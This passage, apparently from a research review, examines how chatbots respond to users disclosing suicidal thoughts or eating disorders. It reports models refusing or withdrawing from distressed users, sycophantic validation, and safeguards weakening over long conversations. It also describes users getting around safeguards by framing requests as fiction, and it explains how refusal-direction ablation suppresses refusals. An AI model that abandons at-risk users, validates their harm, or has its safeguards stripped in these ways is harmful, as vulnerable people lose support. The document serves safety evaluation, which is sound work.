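The team prepared five fictional clients. Each had seven statements, each revealing one known risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. The order differed between clients. The therapists put each statement into their own words, sent it, and checked the reply for five things: whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited the user to keep talking. In July 2025 they rated 829 replies.

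For each of the five, the team estimated the chance $p$ that a therapist would find it in a reply, using the model

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta n + \gamma_r + u_i + v_s$$

Here $n$ is the number of messages so far, and $\gamma_r$ depends on which risk factor the user has just revealed. The terms $u_i$ and $v_s$ allow for differences between therapists and between the prepared statements. If $\beta$ is negative, the feature becomes less common as the conversation goes on.

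The more signs of risk users gave, the less likely OLMo was to invite them to keep talking. It also often failed to acknowledge the risk factor that the user had just mentioned. Judd and colleagues point out that asking people in a clinic about suicide does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, so withdrawing has no obvious benefit. It could be especially harmful to someone who has told nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts.

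The experiment can't show that the signs of risk caused the withdrawal, because every message added a new risk factor and so risk rose with the length of the conversation. OLMo might also stop inviting conversation after seven messages about gardening, and a few harmless conversations of the same length would have shown whether it does. Only one therapist rated each reply, although clinicians in an earlier study agreed fairly well when using the same five criteria (average kappa 0.73).

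A model makes a serious mistake when it withdraws from a suicidal user, but withdrawing is almost the opposite of endorsing suicide. A test that measured only endorsement would therefore score OLMo's withdrawal as a good response.

### Hidden risk in questions about food

Questions about eating disorders pose a different problem, because the request often looks harmless. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,712 prompts by joining a statement about the user to a request, and varied the statement and the request separately.

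| Statement about the user | Request | What the prompt looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Someone who wants to eat well asks what to have today |
| Neutral | Risky | Someone who wants to eat well asks for a very restrictive meal plan |
| Risky | Neutral | Someone with anorexia asks whether an ordinary food is all right |
| Risky | Risky | Someone asks for a very restrictive plan for a friend with bulimia |

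A risky statement could disclose an eating disorder or give a misleading reason for asking, such as claiming to be a professional or to have a specialist's approval. The team gave the prompts to three small and now fairly old models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One of the paper's authors, a clinician who specialises in eating disorders, reviewed 268 of the replies.

The clinician judged up to about 30% of the replies to neutral requests unsafe, and 68.2% of the replies in risky contexts. If the 68.2% figure comes from only one of the four types of prompt, it is based on about 67 replies and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. None of the models consistently refused to give advice when any advice would have been unsafe.

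The gap between 30% and 68.2% could appear even if the models ignored users' disclosures of an eating disorder and gave everyone identical advice. The same sentence about butter can be fine for most people and unsafe for someone with anorexia, so identical advice would score worse in the risky condition. This fits Pucci and colleagues' description of the failure, that models do not adapt to the user.

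They also counted words linked to "food noise" (intrusive and distressing thoughts about food) and found them in nearly every reply that complied. But their lists include common healthy foods, cooking methods and mealtimes. Almost any meal plan would contain some of these, so the finding is weak evidence about whether the models approve of restriction.

### Rival explanations for harmful replies

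Pucci and colleagues suggest that models may learn unsafe advice from web pages that normalise disordered eating. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. Pucci's team, Judd's team and Transluce all studied finished models, and none of them compared models trained with and without accounts of harm. OLMo would suit a follow-up study because researchers could search its public training data for texts that resemble its replies.

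Several other causes could produce the same replies, sometimes together. In August 2025, a California couple filed *Raine v. OpenAI* after the suicide of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and offered to draft a farewell note, and that he got around its safeguards by presenting his questions as research for a story. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The parents' account includes agreement with the user, a long conversation and a misleading request, any of which could have contributed to the replies. Even if all the allegations were true, this one case, like Sam Nelson's, couldn't show how much each contributed.

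People who compare a model's answers often prefer those that agree with them, so training on their preferences can teach the model to agree with users. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) attributes the problem to the effort to make models helpful. Better evidence comes from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that seemingly supportive validation and reassurance could reinforce the simulated user's problem. For example, repeated reassurance can feed a compulsion to seek it.

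The study shows that agreeable replies can do harm, but it doesn't show that training on preferences produced them. A model could also have learned to reassure people from the many reassuring replies on forums. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest, which suggests that developers' choices matter. But these models differ in both their pretraining data and their later training.

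An update to a single chatbot is more informative. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI probably did not repeat all of pretraining for this update, so most of those replies probably depended on something that later training could correct, though not necessarily a tendency to agree.

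**Long conversations.** OpenAI has admitted that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and the study of nine chatbots gives this some support. Concerning behaviour increased over conversations of up to ten turns, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. The simulated users may also have become more difficult, which would increase concerning behaviour too. But when the researchers intervened early, concerning behaviour stayed lower for the next five turns, so what happens early in a conversation seems to affect later replies.

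OLMo also changed as its conversations went on, but it became more distant, not more agreeable. "Weakening safeguards" is therefore too simple a description of how longer conversations affect models. A model might continue in the direction of its own earlier replies, whether warm or cold. Researchers could test this by keeping the user's last message the same and changing only what came before it. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built a test called DelusionEval that puts real transcripts before the message a model must answer. It concerns delusions, but the same design would work for suicidal thoughts.

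**The user's framing** is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because researchers can change the wording of a request without changing the model. In August 2025, HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* described a study in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions 100 times each. The chatbots generally did well when the risk was obviously very high or very low.

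Chatbots have more trouble with indirect requests. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all responded well to direct questions about suicide, but that 5.2 gave harmful replies to 42% of subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. The company that ran this test sells a competing chatbot, which scored 6%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that a campaign group found a similar rate of harmful replies in November 2026. The rate doubled to 82% when the group's testers, posing as children, used simple tricks to get around the safeguards.

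Advocacy groups and competitors have reasons to look for bad results, and they define what counts as harmful. The doubling is more convincing than either rate alone, because the same group applied its standards to both sets of replies. Still, framing explains only when a model gives a harmful reply, not where it learned the material and perhaps the attitude.

### What happens inside a model that reads a suicidal message

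In *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models more than 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, nearly half of them from a Reddit support forum. The models included GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. The posts are accounts of harm, but here the models read them as messages from a user and had to reply.

An automated judge checked each reply for 29 faults. On the Reddit posts, the share of replies with at least one fault ranged from 17.8% to 63.9% across models. Most of the risk came from replies that paid too little attention to what the person had written or refused to engage. Phi-4-mini avoided engaging with 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5% to 18.9%. Most of the other models rarely did.

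Uncritical agreement was one of the five kinds of fault, but not the main one. This is some evidence against the idea that models learn approval from accounts of harm and repeat it to users in distress. However, agreement had less chance to appear than in the simulated conversations, because a single post contains no long conversation and often no plan for the model to approve.

The team then looked for the cause of the refusals. At each layer of a model, they averaged its internal activity $h$ over ordinary harmful instructions and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

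$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

This difference is called a refusal direction, because activity along it tends to accompany refusals. The team left suicide and self-harm out of the instructions they used to find it. To suppress refusals, they scaled the direction to length one, which gives $\hat{d}$, and removed that part of the activity while the model was replying:

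$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

They did this in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models that refused most. Both then refused less, so a mechanism that developers want for dangerous requests also seems to make models turn away people asking for support. But the replies that replaced the refusals were not reliably safer, and in several cases were riskier. Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts had much the same result.

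A written protocol from clinicians worked better. It described how to acknowledge what the person had said, check whether they were safe, and help them reach other people. With the protocol in the prompt, models refused less and their replies had fewer faults. Their training hadn't changed, so they had already learned enough to respond better but did not do so by default. The protocol covered the tone and structure of the reply and the limits of what the model should help with, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these.
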